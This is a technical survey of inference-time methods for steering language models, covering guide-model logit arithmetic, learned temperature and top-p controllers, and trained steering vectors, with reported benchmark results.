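Logit arithmetic needs two small models because its reward is a ratio. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, train a single small model, $\pi_r$, whose own log-probabilities are the reward. They call it an autoregressive reward model. Its training data are pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$:

$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta_r \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \beta_r \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\Big)$$

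This is the DPO loss without the reference model, so training does not tie the guide to a particular base model, and no untuned copy needs to run beside it.

To score the next token, the guide reads the prompt and the text so far and outputs a log-probability for every token in the vocabulary. The sampler then draws from

$$p(v) \propto p_{\text{base}}(v)\, \pi_r(v)^{1/\beta}$$

The guide scores every candidate in one pass, whereas ARGS needs a reward-model evaluation for each. Xu and colleagues prove that, in principle, a reward of this form can replace any other without changing the optimum. For any reward $r$, the log of $e^{r}/\sum e^{r}$ is a log-probability that differs from $r$ only by a constant for each prompt. The proof covers whole responses, but sampling one token at a time is still an approximation.

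GenARM, using a 7B guide and a 7B base model, won 48.0% of its comparisons against a DPO-tuned model and lost 45.1%, with GPT-4 as the judge. It took 7.3 seconds to generate 128 tokens, while a shortened version of Transfer Q took 130.5 seconds.

Xu and colleagues then used a 7B guide on the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Tulu 2, open models that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. The guided models beat DPO at 7B and nearly matched it at 13B. At 70B, guidance recovered over 70% of DPO's improvement in win rate against the 7B model. For win rate against GPT-4's answers, the share was about 50%, or 60% after correcting for length.

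Whether GenARM outperforms best-of-16 also depends on which model's answers they are judged against. GenARM won head to head, but best-of-16 had the higher length-corrected win rate against GPT-4. Xu and colleagues attribute this to best-of-16's much shorter answers, since the correction raises the score of shorter answers.

### Drift

A guide for each user would need far more preference data than one person provides. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Drift*, avoid training guides by prompting one small model in several ways. The logits under "You are an emotional AI assistant" minus those under "You are an AI assistant" give a direction for "emotional". They do this for about 40 attributes and weight each one by how well it explains the user's choices:

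$$z'(v) = z_L(v) + \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_i p_i \big[z_i(v) - z_0(v)\big]$$

Here $z_i$ comes from the prompt with attribute $i$ and $z_0$ from the plain prompt. To find the weights $p_i$, the program computes how much each attribute prompt raises the log-probability of the responses the user preferred and subtracts the increase for the rejected ones. It then scales the vector of these differences to length 1, without gradient descent. Generation uses only the seven attributes with the largest weights. For a real user who was learning a language, "concise" scored highest and "old-fashioned" lowest.

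With 100 examples per synthetic persona, an 8B Llama guided by a 1B model produced a better response than the unguided Llama in 61% of comparisons according to a reward model, and 63% according to a GPT judge. DPO on the same examples reached 53% and 52%. The evidence on real people is limited to preference predictions for six users and a few sample responses. The main comparison also lacks an obvious baseline, putting the chosen attributes in the large model's own prompt.

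Drift is more automated than the other methods here. Proxy-tuning and GenARM are forms of fitted control, since someone has to tune a guide model for each behaviour. Drift turns a word into a change in the logits without training, and fits only the weights on these changes.

### Guides that are worse than the model they guide

A small guide might make the large model fail on problems that only the large model can solve. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) tested this by using a 1.5B reasoning model to guide Qwen2.5-32B, which had no reasoning training.

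| Test | 1.5B guide | 32B unguided | 32B guided | 32B trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 45.8 |
| PhD-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 55.6 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 75.4 |

The guide improved the large model on science and programming, even though it was clearly weaker than the large model in both. Across six tests, guidance closed 30% of the gap between the large model and the fully trained model, which had learned from 800,000 examples.

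The average score can rise even if the guide spoils some answers that the large model would have got right. Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce these losses by retraining the guide with DPO on maths problems that only one of the two models had solved, with the correct answer as the preferred one in each pair. Maths scores rose by a further 3.7% (relative), but programming scores fell from 54.1 to 52.4, which they attribute to the lack of programming pairs.

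A guided large model can also perform worse than its guide. In the proxy-tuning experiments, a 7B model tuned for code solved 53.6% of a set of data-science problems, while the 70B model it guided solved 50.6%. A directly tuned 70B model solved 67.6%. The formula can also be read as the tuned small model plus the difference between the two untuned models, $z_+ + (z_L - z_-)$. Liu and colleagues suspect that this difference, the benefit of more general pretraining, adds little once the small model has specialised.

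In *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that the guided model wrote worse code than its guide, and they identified very unlikely tokens as one cause. If the tuned small model gives a token a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the untuned one $10^{-9}$, the formula multiplies that token's probability by 1,000, although it is implausible under both small models. They added a gate that blocks any increase in a token's probability unless at least one small model gives the token a probability above a threshold. The gate still allows decreases.

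With the gate, the guided model scored higher on code than the guide itself. On three maths competitions, gated guidance from the same 1.7B pair raised the score of an untuned Qwen3-4B from 13.6% to 33.0% and that of an untuned Qwen3-14B from 25.9% to 41.1%. Mitchell and colleagues had tried a similar filter on chat responses, where it made little difference.

### Different vocabularies

The formula adds logits token by token, so all the models need the same vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues avoid this requirement by matching each token to the one with the closest spelling in the other vocabulary. Their Qwen guide raised the scores of Llama, OLMo and EXAONE models on a maths test by up to 25.9 percentage points.

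Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, convert every model to a shared alphabet of bytes. Their program tracks all the valid token sequences that could cover the text so far, groups them by the next byte and adds up their probabilities. This preserves each model's distribution almost exactly. They used a 1B OLMo pair to guide an untuned Llama-3.1-8B:

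| Test | 1B tuned | 8B untuned | 8B guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 51.9 | 55.3 | 76.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 35.2 | 27.8 | 59.5 |
| Open-ended instructions (AlpacaEval 2) | 33.5 | 0.9 | 33.5 |

The guided model did much better than the guide on maths and knowledge but only matched it on open-ended instructions. Generation is slower because the program has to sample each byte separately, and an English token averages about 4.5 characters.

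### The cost of running extra models

Proxy-tuning took about 2.4 times as long as an ordinary tuned model at 13B and 1.5 times as long at 70B, where the two 7B models add relatively less time. Most of the delay comes from running the models one after another. A pilot version that ran them in parallel was about as fast as the tuned model but used three GPUs. Drift needs a pass through the small model for each attribute, plus one for the plain prompt.

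The guided model often picks the same token as the small tuned model, so the small model can draft several tokens for the other models to check in one pass. Mitchell and colleagues used this technique, called speculative decoding, to speed up a guided 70B Llama from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second without changing its output. The directly tuned 70B model ran at 9.3 tokens per second without speculative decoding, though it could use the technique too.

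Guiding fewer tokens also reduces computation. Proxy-tuning changed the untuned model's top choice at only 13% to 25% of positions, most often near the start. *Well Begun is Half Done*, a 2025 paper on weak-to-strong decoding, uses a small tuned model to write only the opening, and the large untuned model continues alone. Liu and colleagues found that guiding just the first few tokens had limited effect because the untuned model tended to repeat itself endlessly. Checking at every step whether to intervene may be safer. When Hu and colleagues used a small value model to steer a much larger language model, their sparse steering often worked best with even fewer interventions than in their other experiments.

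When a large model will be used heavily, training the guidance into it may take less compute than applying the guidance at inference time. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) does this with the small models' log-ratio as the training reward. Reinforcement learning on a small model, followed by about four hours of transfer on eight GPUs, produced a better 7B model than the same number of reinforcement learning steps directly on the 7B model.

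Yang and colleagues used the guided model to write training data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the correct guided answers, and it then scored 36.1% without the guides, compared with 33.0% for the guided model. Guidance also helped them choose a guide before training. Across four checkpoints in each of three domains, guided scores mostly matched the pattern of results from training on the same guide. The exception was an early code checkpoint that did much worse under guidance than in training.

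## Learned controllers for sampling settings

Value functions and guide models usually require extra compute for a second network. Changing temperature and top-p takes almost no compute, since the sampler only divides the logits by a number and drops the least likely tokens. Operators usually keep both fixed, but several recent methods train a small network to choose them, either once per prompt or at every token.

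### Why one setting suits some tokens badly

Suppose that to solve a maths problem, a model has to choose one of three approaches, of which only the third works, and then do 20 calculations. At temperature 1, it gives the approaches probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. In each calculation, it gives the right result a probability of 90% and two wrong results probabilities of 7% and 3%.

| Temperature | Right result in one calculation | First approach | Second approach | Third approach |
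|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 68% | 47% | 33% | 19% |

At a low temperature, the model gets the calculations right but almost never picks the third approach. Raising the temperature makes it pick that approach more often, but it then gets the calculations wrong. The chance of a correct solution is about 2% at temperature 0.5, 1% at 1 and almost zero at 2, and no single temperature reaches 3%. Using temperature 2 to choose the approach and 0.5 for the calculations raises the chance to 17%.

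Top-p adapts a little by itself, because it keeps fewer tokens when a few of them hold most of the probability. At temperature 1, a cutoff of 0.9 removes both wrong results, but it also removes the third approach, since the first two already add up to 90%. A cutoff of 0.95 keeps the third approach but also the more common wrong result, so the chance of success is only 2%. Someone who knew the answer could tune both settings and reach 9% with temperature 0.95 and top-p 0.91, but that pair would suit few other problems.

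In *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) used maths problems to train a language model together with a policy that set its sampling temperature. The policy learned to set high temperatures at words such as "assume" and "consider" and low ones during calculations.

### AutoDeco

*The End of Manual Decoding* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoDeco, which freezes the language model and trains two small networks, called heads, on top of it. One head takes the model's final hidden state and outputs a temperature for the next token. The other takes the same state and that temperature and outputs a top-p cutoff.

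Nobody knows the right temperature for a given token, so the heads learn from correct solutions to maths problems. Training minimises the SFT loss, computed after the heads' settings have changed the probabilities. Lowering the temperature makes the solution's next token more probable when it is the model's top choice, while raising the temperature helps when the token is far down the list. The temperature head in effect learns to predict when the model's first choice is likely to be wrong.

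The ordinary top-p cutoff gives its head nothing to learn from. A token is either in or out, so moving the cutoff slightly usually changes no probability at all, and the gradient is zero. When the cutoff does cross a token, that token's probability jumps, and a jump has no gradient either. During training, AutoDeco instead multiplies each token's probability by a soft mask and renormalises:

$$m = \exp\big(-\alpha \, \mathrm{ReLU}(c - P)\big)$$

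Here $P$ is the cutoff, $c$ is the total probability of all tokens down to and including this one, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The steepness $\alpha$ is 30. In the example above, with $P$ = 0.9, the third approach has $c$ = 1, so its probability is multiplied by exp(−3), or about 0.05, instead of becoming zero. A slightly higher $P$ would shrink it slightly less, so the head receives a gradient.

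Training skips about 60%, chosen at random, of the tokens for which the model's top choice is already correct, because there are many of them and they would push the predicted temperatures too low. The loss gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigned very low probability, because these would push the temperatures too high. Training takes about 400 steps on 6,000 examples, and the heads add only 1–2% to generation time.

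In the October 2025 preprint, AutoDeco raised average maths accuracy by 3.5 points on Llama-Nemotron-8B and 0.5 on Qwen3-30B, compared with sampling at temperature 1 without a cutoff. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) revised the scores for the conference version, which reduced the gains to 3.2 and 0.1. The table gives the revised maths scores. The last two columns compare AutoDeco with whichever baseline did better.

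| Model | Greedy | Temperature 1 | AutoDeco | Gain, maths | Gain, general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 44.67 | 43.86 | 47.05 | 2.38 | 1.29 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 31.83 | 35.59 | 38.24 | 2.65 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.92 | 60.79 | 62.06 | 1.27 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 54.17 | 57.41 | 57.47 | 0.06 | 1.21 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 69.92 | 69.16 | 71.22 | 1.30 | 0.27 |

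The general tests cover science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions, so the heads also worked on subjects they were not trained on. Wang and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-30B gained little on maths because it writes much shorter answers, which makes its accuracy less sensitive to sampling.

The AutoDeco researchers also used the test questions themselves to find the best fixed temperature and top-p for each test. AutoDeco scored within one point of these tuned settings. It saves work, because operators could not tune this way in practice and the best settings vary a lot. For Llama-Nemotron-8B, the best temperature was 0.8 on one maths competition and 0.3 on a set of science questions. However, if a well-chosen fixed pair does about as well, most of the gain probably comes from finding suitable settings for each kind of question, and little from varying them token by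 token.

Users can also ask AutoDeco in words for less randomness. At first the heads responded only occasionally, so Wang and colleagues trained them to predict lower settings after requests for low diversity and higher ones after requests for high diversity. A request for low diversity then cut the average temperature from 0.72 to 0.61, and the temperature fell on 99 of 100 questions. But the heads had not learned how far to lower it. A request for "no randomness" also produced only a modest drop, when the temperature should have fallen to near zero.

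### Learned decoding adapters

AutoDeco trains its heads on finished solutions, without testing whether the settings they output lead to correct answers. *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* (Su, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead trains controllers, called decoding adapters, using reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. The language model again stays frozen.

The per-prompt adapter makes one decision. It reads a vector $e$ that represents the prompt and a budget $B$, the number of responses the operator can afford to sample. It then picks one configuration $a$ for the whole generation. A problem with one decision and one reward is called a contextual bandit, and the adapter $\pi$ maximises

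$$J = \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,a)] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\,[H(\pi(\cdot \mid x))], \qquad x = [e; B]$$

The reward $r$ measures success within the budget, for example whether at least one of eight responses is correct. The budget matters because a risky configuration makes more sense with eight attempts than with one. The term $H$ is the entropy of the adapter's choices, and rewarding it keeps the adapter trying different configurations.

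The per-token adapter chooses a temperature at every step. Its input is $x_t = [e_t; b_t]$, where $e_t$ comes from the current hidden state and $b_t$ is the number of tokens left before the length limit. Each choice affects the text that later choices depend on, and the only reward comes at the end. Su and colleagues model this as a Markov decision process that is partially observable, since the adapter receives only a compressed version of the model's state.

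To build the per-prompt adapter's menu, they started with 180 combinations of temperature, top-p and two other cutoffs, and tried them on validation questions. They then added configurations one at a time, each time taking the one that solved the most questions still unsolved by the rest of the menu. This approximately maximises

$$F(S) = \sum_x \max_{s \in S} R(x, s)$$

where $R(x,s)$ is the reward on question $x$ with configuration $s$. The procedure favours configurations that complement each other over ones with similar strengths. Some of the apparent variety may be luck, though, since two runs of the same random configuration also solve different questions. The maths menu has six configurations. The per-token adapter has four temperatures: 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.25.

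Su and colleagues could not train the per-token adapter stably until they removed prompts with very sparse or noisy rewards and ignored tokens to which the model already gave a probability above 95%. At those tokens, every available temperature produces nearly the same text, so the adapter learns very little from the choice, which adds noise to the gradient.

The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on MATH, a set of competition problems, with step-by-step instructions added to 30% of the prompts.

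| Adapter | Measure | Best fixed setting | Adapter without budget | Adapter with budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per prompt | One response correct | 72.10 | 73.60 | 74.20 |
| Per prompt | At least one of eight correct | 77.10 | 78.80 | 79.80 |
| Per token | One response correct | 72.10 | 77.95 | 82.33 |

The per-token adapter's reported gain of "up to 10.2%" over greedy decoding is in percentage points. The per-prompt adapter's "2–3%" is roughly the relative gain, which is 1.2 to 2.7 points. Each score is uncertain by about 1.2 points either way, so the smallest gains may be due to chance. On prompts without the added instructions, TURN, an earlier automatic method, scored 72.72, almost the same as the per-prompt adapter's 72.90. The adapter did better on programming, raising the share of correct single responses from 14.8% to 19.7%.

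A per-token adapter given only the entropy of the next-token distribution scored 72.03, no better than greedy decoding. Entropy was enough for deciding when to call a value model in Hu and colleagues' sparse steering, but the information useful to the adapter seems to be elsewhere in the hidden state. Su and colleagues looked for a simple rule behind the adapter's choices and did not find one.

The 10-point gain is hard to explain. A single response from the per-token adapter was correct more often than a set of eight responses at the best fixed setting included a correct one. The adapter mostly chose greedy decoding, so it would have to depart from greedy decoding at just the right moments, which rarely happened in eight random attempts. This is possible, but the result needs replication.

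### A summarisation policy and its reward

A text has no single correct summary, so the designer has to choose what to reward. In *Test-Time Adaptive Decoding Policy via Learning for Self-Improving Generation*, Bhardwaj, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that sets the temperature between 0.2 and 1.2 and top-p between 0.8 and 1. Half of the reward's weight is on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary. The rest depends on length and important source words, with penalties for repetition and for a missing final full stop.

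On book chapters, a 2-billion-parameter Granite model earned a reward of 0.147 with greedy decoding, 0.212 at a fixed temperature of 0.3 and 0.277 with the policy, which was trained on the same reward. The headline gain of 88% is over greedy decoding, and the gain over the fixed temperature is 31%. When Bhardwaj and colleagues trained and tested a policy on ROUGE-L alone, using scientific articles, it scored 0.169, against 0.170 for the fixed temperature. The original policy therefore seems to have learned mainly to satisfy the other terms in the reward. The experiments include no human ratings, so it is unclear whether readers would prefer the results.

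The baselines are also weak. A temperature of 0.3 beat greedy decoding on all three datasets with both models, so a higher fixed temperature might have achieved much of the policy's gain.

### Does the setting need to change at every token?

In *TempQuant*, Athmaram, Ma and Rao (2026) compressed Qwen3-4B to 3 bits per weight and chose a fixed pair of sampling settings that kept its next-token probabilities close to the original model's. They compared this pair with AutoDeco-style heads trained for the same goal. The table shows accuracy on MATH, where the original model scores about 95%.

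| Requested temperature | Compressed model | With a better fixed pair | With per-token heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15.20 | 53.00 | 52.10 |
| 0.6 | 29.90 | 52.35 | 51.35 |
| 1.0 | 50.40 | 49.00 | 51.90 |

At the two lower temperatures, the compressed model usually repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Breaking these loops mostly required a higher temperature, which can be set without the heads. The heads did better than a fixed setting only at a temperature of 1.0, and they increased the time per token by 18–34%.

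Per-token control has more potential than these scores suggest. Where compression had changed the model's top choice, a higher temperature usually brought the probabilities closest to the original, while a lower one usually did elsewhere. A controller with access to the original model at every token removed 84% of the KL divergence at 0.6. The trained heads had to infer from the compressed model's logits whether the top choice had changed. They were also sensitive to the training objective, and reversing the direction of the KL divergence cut their MATH score at 0.6 to 16.88, well below the score without control.

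Changing the temperature too often can hurt performance. In Zhou and colleagues' joint training, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 49.42% with one temperature per prompt and 47.87% with a new temperature chosen at every token. It averaged 50.80% with a policy that also learned when to leave the temperature unchanged.

For conversation, choosing the sampling settings once per prompt may be enough. Kong and Lin (2026), in *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates*, infer the type of conversation from a Llama model's hidden states and set the temperature to suit it. On open-ended instructions, their method had a length-corrected win rate of 30.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best of four fixed temperatures, but it did worse than greedy decoding on maths word problems. The method is only partly automatic, because they chose the temperatures for nine conversation types by hand, from 0.3 for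 "rigorous" to 1.5 for "playful".

### What sampling settings cannot change

Temperature never reorders the tokens and top-p only removes them from the bottom of the list, which limits what any controller can do with these settings. The $k$-th ranked token can't get a probability above $1/k$, because every token above it gets at least as much. In the opening example, no controller could make the model pick the third approach more than a third of the time. A response that needs the model's second-ranked token at ten particular places has a probability below 1 in 1,000. These controllers change how randomly the model samples among tokens it already gives high probability, whereas a value function or guide model can move the third token to first place.

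Learned settings may also help little when a model is already working well. The uncompressed Qwen3-4B in *TempQuant* averaged between 74.1% and 75.5% on four tests at all three temperatures. In *AdaPlanBench* (2026), a test of planning by AI agents, changing the temperature from 0 to 1 moved accuracy by no more than 3% on any model that let the researchers set it. Learned settings seem most useful when the default is a bad fit, as with a compressed model that loops or a service that receives many kinds of question. Controllers that branch and stop whole reasoning attempts have more room to improve results, because they can also decide where to use computation.

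Customers often cannot use even these limited controls. *AdaPlanBench* notes that users cannot set the temperature on GPT-5 models. AutoDeco and the decoding adapters need the model's hidden states, so only the provider of a closed model could install them.

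## Learning steering vectors from examples, preferences and rewards

Unlike temperature and top-p, a steering vector can change the model's ranking of tokens. A vector has thousands of numbers, too many to set by hand. The simplest way to find them is to take an average. Researchers also train vectors by gradient descent, and some train small networks that set the strength or direction of steering at each token.

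### The difference between two averages

To steer a model towards honesty, a developer collects questions that each have an honest and a dishonest answer, such as "Yes" and "No" to "Is the sky often blue?". A program runs the model on each question with each answer appended and records the residual stream at the answer token, in one layer. The steering vector is the mean difference, as Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, write it:

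$$v = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\,y_+,\,y_-) \in D} \big[a(x, y_+) - a(x, y_-)\big]$$

Here $a$ is the recorded activation, $y_+$ the answer that shows the behaviour and $y_-$ the one that does not. This method is called Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA). Glass and colleagues found their brevity direction in much the same way. CAA needs no gradient descent and only a few hundred pairs. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that vectors computed from 200 to 500 examples hardly changed from one sample to the next, while vectors computed from 5 to 30 examples varied widely.

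The average includes everything that differs between the two sets of answers. If the honest answer always had the label "(A)", the vector would partly represent the letter A, so Tan and colleagues shuffled the labels. The formula also contains no test of whether adding the vector makes the behaviour more likely.

### Training the vector

Gradient descent does check this. The program freezes the model, adds $v$ to its activations, and adjusts $v$ to lower a loss. The simplest choice is the SFT loss, with the vector as the only thing that learns:

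$$L_{\text{LM}}(v) = -\sum_t \log p\big(y^c_t \mid x, y^c_{<t};\; h + \alpha v\big)$$

The response $y^c$ contains the target concept, for example by mentioning apple trees. The loss requires only such responses and their instructions.

ReFT-r1 also uses a language-modelling loss, with sparsity constraints. According to *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026), it applies the vector during training only to activations that already express the concept. The same direction must therefore both detect the concept in a text and produce it.

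Preference losses also use a response that lacks the concept. Bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO) is the DPO loss with a vector in place of new weights:

$$L_{\text{BiPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(d\beta \left[\log \frac{p(y_w \mid x;\, h + dv)}{p(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{p(y_l \mid x;\, h + dv)}{p(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The program sets $d$ to 1 or −1 at random. When $d$ is −1, it subtracts the vector and treats the rejected response as the preferred one. This trains a single vector to promote the behaviour when added and suppress it when subtracted.

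Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, suspect that the division by the unsteered model's probabilities holds BiPO back. It keeps the steered model near the reference model, but people often steer towards text that the reference model would almost never write, such as a programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. Their own loss, RePS, drops the division and averages over the length of each response:

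$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta^+}{|y^c|} \log p(y^c \mid x;\, h + \alpha v) - \frac{1}{|y|} \log p(y \mid x;\, h + \alpha v)$$

$$\beta^+ = \max\big(\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y^c \mid x),\; 1\big)$$

The weight $\beta^+$ is larger when the unsteered model is less likely to write the wanted response $y^c$ compared with its ordinary response $y$. To compute the matching term for suppression, $\Delta^-$, the program removes any positive component of $h$ along $v$ and treats the ordinary response as preferred. The full loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta^+) - \log\sigma(\Delta^-)$. Wu and colleagues also made training more stable by drawing the strength $\alpha$ at random.

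YaPO moves the vector into the feature space of a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that encodes an activation as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero, and decodes the list back into the activation. Many features match something a person can name. Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026), in *YaPO*, add a learned vector to the list before decoding:

$$h' = \text{Dec}\big(\text{ReLU}(\text{Enc}(h) + d\lambda v)\big) + \big(h - \text{Dec}(\text{Enc}(h))\big)$$

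The last bracket restores whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The loss is BiPO's, with $h'$ as the steered activation. Bounhar and colleagues call the method reference-free, although the loss still divides by the unsteered model's probabilities.

YaPO was tested on questions about everyday customs in countries that share a language. Its training loss fell below 0.1 within 150 steps, while BiPO's was still above 0.3 after 600. YaPO's accuracy was much closer to that of the difference of means, a plain averaging method. On Portuguese questions, Gemma-2-2B scored 24.1% without steering, 28.9% with BiPO, 41.0% with the difference of means and 41.7% with YaPO.

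### AxBench

AxBench is a benchmark for steering towards hundreds of concepts, so it is harder to succeed on by luck than a test of one or two behaviours. Each of its main subsets has 500 concepts, drawn from sparse-autoencoder features, with 72 training examples of each. In the version that Wu and colleagues ran, the steered model answers ten new instructions per concept, five for choosing the steering strength and five for the final score.

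A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The score is the harmonic mean of these ratings:

$$s = \frac{3}{1/s_{\text{concept}} + 1/s_{\text{instruction}} + 1/s_{\text{fluency}}}$$

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give an overall score of 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the overall score 0, as when a model writes about apple trees in perfect prose but ignores the question.

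The table gives average scores for steering at layer 20 of two Gemma-2 models. Every method except prompting adds one vector at that layer.

| Method | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| BiPO | 0.173 | 0.217 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Language-modelling loss, random strengths | 0.568 | 0.788 |
| RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 |
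| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |

Training the vector more than doubled the score on the 9B model, but only with a suitable loss; training with the BiPO loss did no better than averaging. Both groups that report weak results for BiPO were proposing a competing method, though Wu and colleagues gave every loss the same tuning budget.

Most of the improvement over averaging comes from training on the wanted responses. Preference pairs add a little more, though this extra gain is small on larger models. On Gemma-3-27B, RePS scored 1.269, training with the language-modelling loss scored 1.228 and prompting scored 1.547. These scores are not comparable with those in the table because they come from a different test, with 100 concepts and longer answers.

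Vectors have a clearer advantage when a user tries to override the developer's instructions. Wu and colleagues used vectors and system prompts to suppress 20 rule-like behaviours, such as including a telephone number, while users told the model to ignore its system prompt. On the 27B model, the RePS vector scored 0.734 and the best system prompt 0.275. The vector's score depended on the layer, and on the 9B model it was 0.952 at layer 20 but 0.518 at layer 31, slightly below the prompt's 0.561.

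### Learning from what a prompt does

Because prompting beat single vectors, Heyman and Vandeputte looked at what a prompt does to the activations. They ran a model twice on the same response, once with the steering instruction and once without, and subtracted the activations. When they prompted Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, the difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector is equally strong at every token.

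Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), learns a direction $z$ and a rule for its strength:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, \text{ReLU}(w \cdot h + b)\, z$$

If $b$ is −2, a token with $w \cdot h = 1$ gets no steering and a token with $w \cdot h = 5$ gets a strength of 3. The operator still sets the multiplier $\alpha$. Training adjusts $w$, $b$ and $z$ to minimise the squared difference between the steered activations and the prompted ones, in the steered layer and every later layer. An alternative loss raises the likelihood of the prompted response.

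The training data are pairs of prompts, one with the instruction and one without, and the model's responses to the prompts with the instruction. For personality traits, judge models discard responses that lack the trait or make little sense. The vector is therefore trained only on cases where prompting worked, so it can in principle outperform prompting.

The next table shows how strongly three models expressed an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating persona, on a scale of 0 to 100. Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted each method's strength until its text was as coherent as the prompted model's.

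| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector, constant strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, constant strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the steering strength by token helps a lot with a vector in only one layer, but hardly at all with a vector in every layer. This may be because later layers redistribute the effect of constant steering to the appropriate tokens. Heyman and Vandeputte found that activations under constant steering were a poor match for those under prompting in the layer where they applied it, but a better match in later layers.

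Results on AxBench are similar. On the 9B model, imitating prompted activations in one layer scored 0.903 with constant strength and 0.900 with PSR's variable strength, so the gain over earlier vectors came from the training target. On the 2B model, the likelihood loss worked better than imitation, and PSR raised its score from 0.504 to 0.618. With PSR in every layer, the scores were 0.871 on the 2B model and 1.120 on the 9B model, both above prompting. HyperSteer, which generates its intervention from a written description, scored 0.742 and 1.091. PSR's gain on the 2B model came with answers that were noticeably less relevant to the question.

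Format instructions, such as a request for a certain number of sections, are harder. On Gemma-2-9B, the best PSR variant followed 71.9% of them, compared with 85.7% for prompting. Some of these instructions include a number, and one vector cannot represent both "two sections" and "three sections". Combining a prompt with a single-layer PSR worked best, reaching 93.1% at about the same coherence as the prompt alone. According to the conference summary of *Steer Like the LLM*, the method handles single instructions but cannot yet replace a full system prompt.

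### Setting the strength from the activations' usual range

PSR needs training for each behaviour. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, compute the strength from statistics instead. They collect prompts on which the model already shows the wanted behaviour, and measure where the activations lie in each layer. At every token, the rule then applies the largest strength that keeps the activation inside that region:

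$$\alpha = \max \alpha' \quad \text{such that} \quad d_M\big(\text{PCA}(h + \alpha' v)\big) \le \epsilon$$

PCA compresses the activation to a few dimensions. The Mahalanobis distance $d_M$ gives more weight to differences in directions where the examples vary little. The limit $\epsilon$ is set so that 95% of the examples fall inside it. The condition is a quadratic inequality in $\alpha'$, so the program can solve it directly. If no strength brings the activation inside the region, the rule uses the one that brings it closest.

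In one dimension, suppose the examples centre on 5 and the limit is 2, so the region runs from 3 to 7. With a vector of length 1, an activation at 1 gets a strength of 6 and an activation at 6.5 gets 0.5. An activation at 8 is already past 7, so it gets −1. The rule steers only in layers where the vector separates good examples from bad ones well enough.

Vogels and colleagues compared this rule with fixed strengths of 1 and 1.5 and with MERA, an earlier adaptive rule based on a probe's predicted error. The table shows their results averaged over six models and three tests with free-form answers. The middle column is the share of unwanted responses that steering corrected, with a penalty if steering made behaviour worse. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is, so lower values indicate more natural text.

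| Rule for the strength | Share corrected | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Fixed at 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.55 | 4.7 |

The adaptive rule corrected far more responses than fixed steering, with a modest rise in perplexity. MERA sometimes steered so strongly that the text collapsed into fragments. Part of the adaptive rule's advantage over fixed steering may come from stronger steering overall. On Gemma-2-2B, the fixed strength of 1 averaged 0.08 across layers and tokens, while the adaptive rule averaged between 0.12 and 0.33. On the test where their average strengths were closest (0.08 and 0.12), they corrected almost the same share of responses (0.93 and 0.92). A comparison at equal average strength would show how much adapting the strength contributes.

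### Choosing a direction at every token

If a program can check the answers, a vector can be trained with a reward instead of example responses to imitate. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* reports that a fixed vector in each layer can match full fine-tuning on maths problems. A policy could also change the steering direction while the model writes its response.

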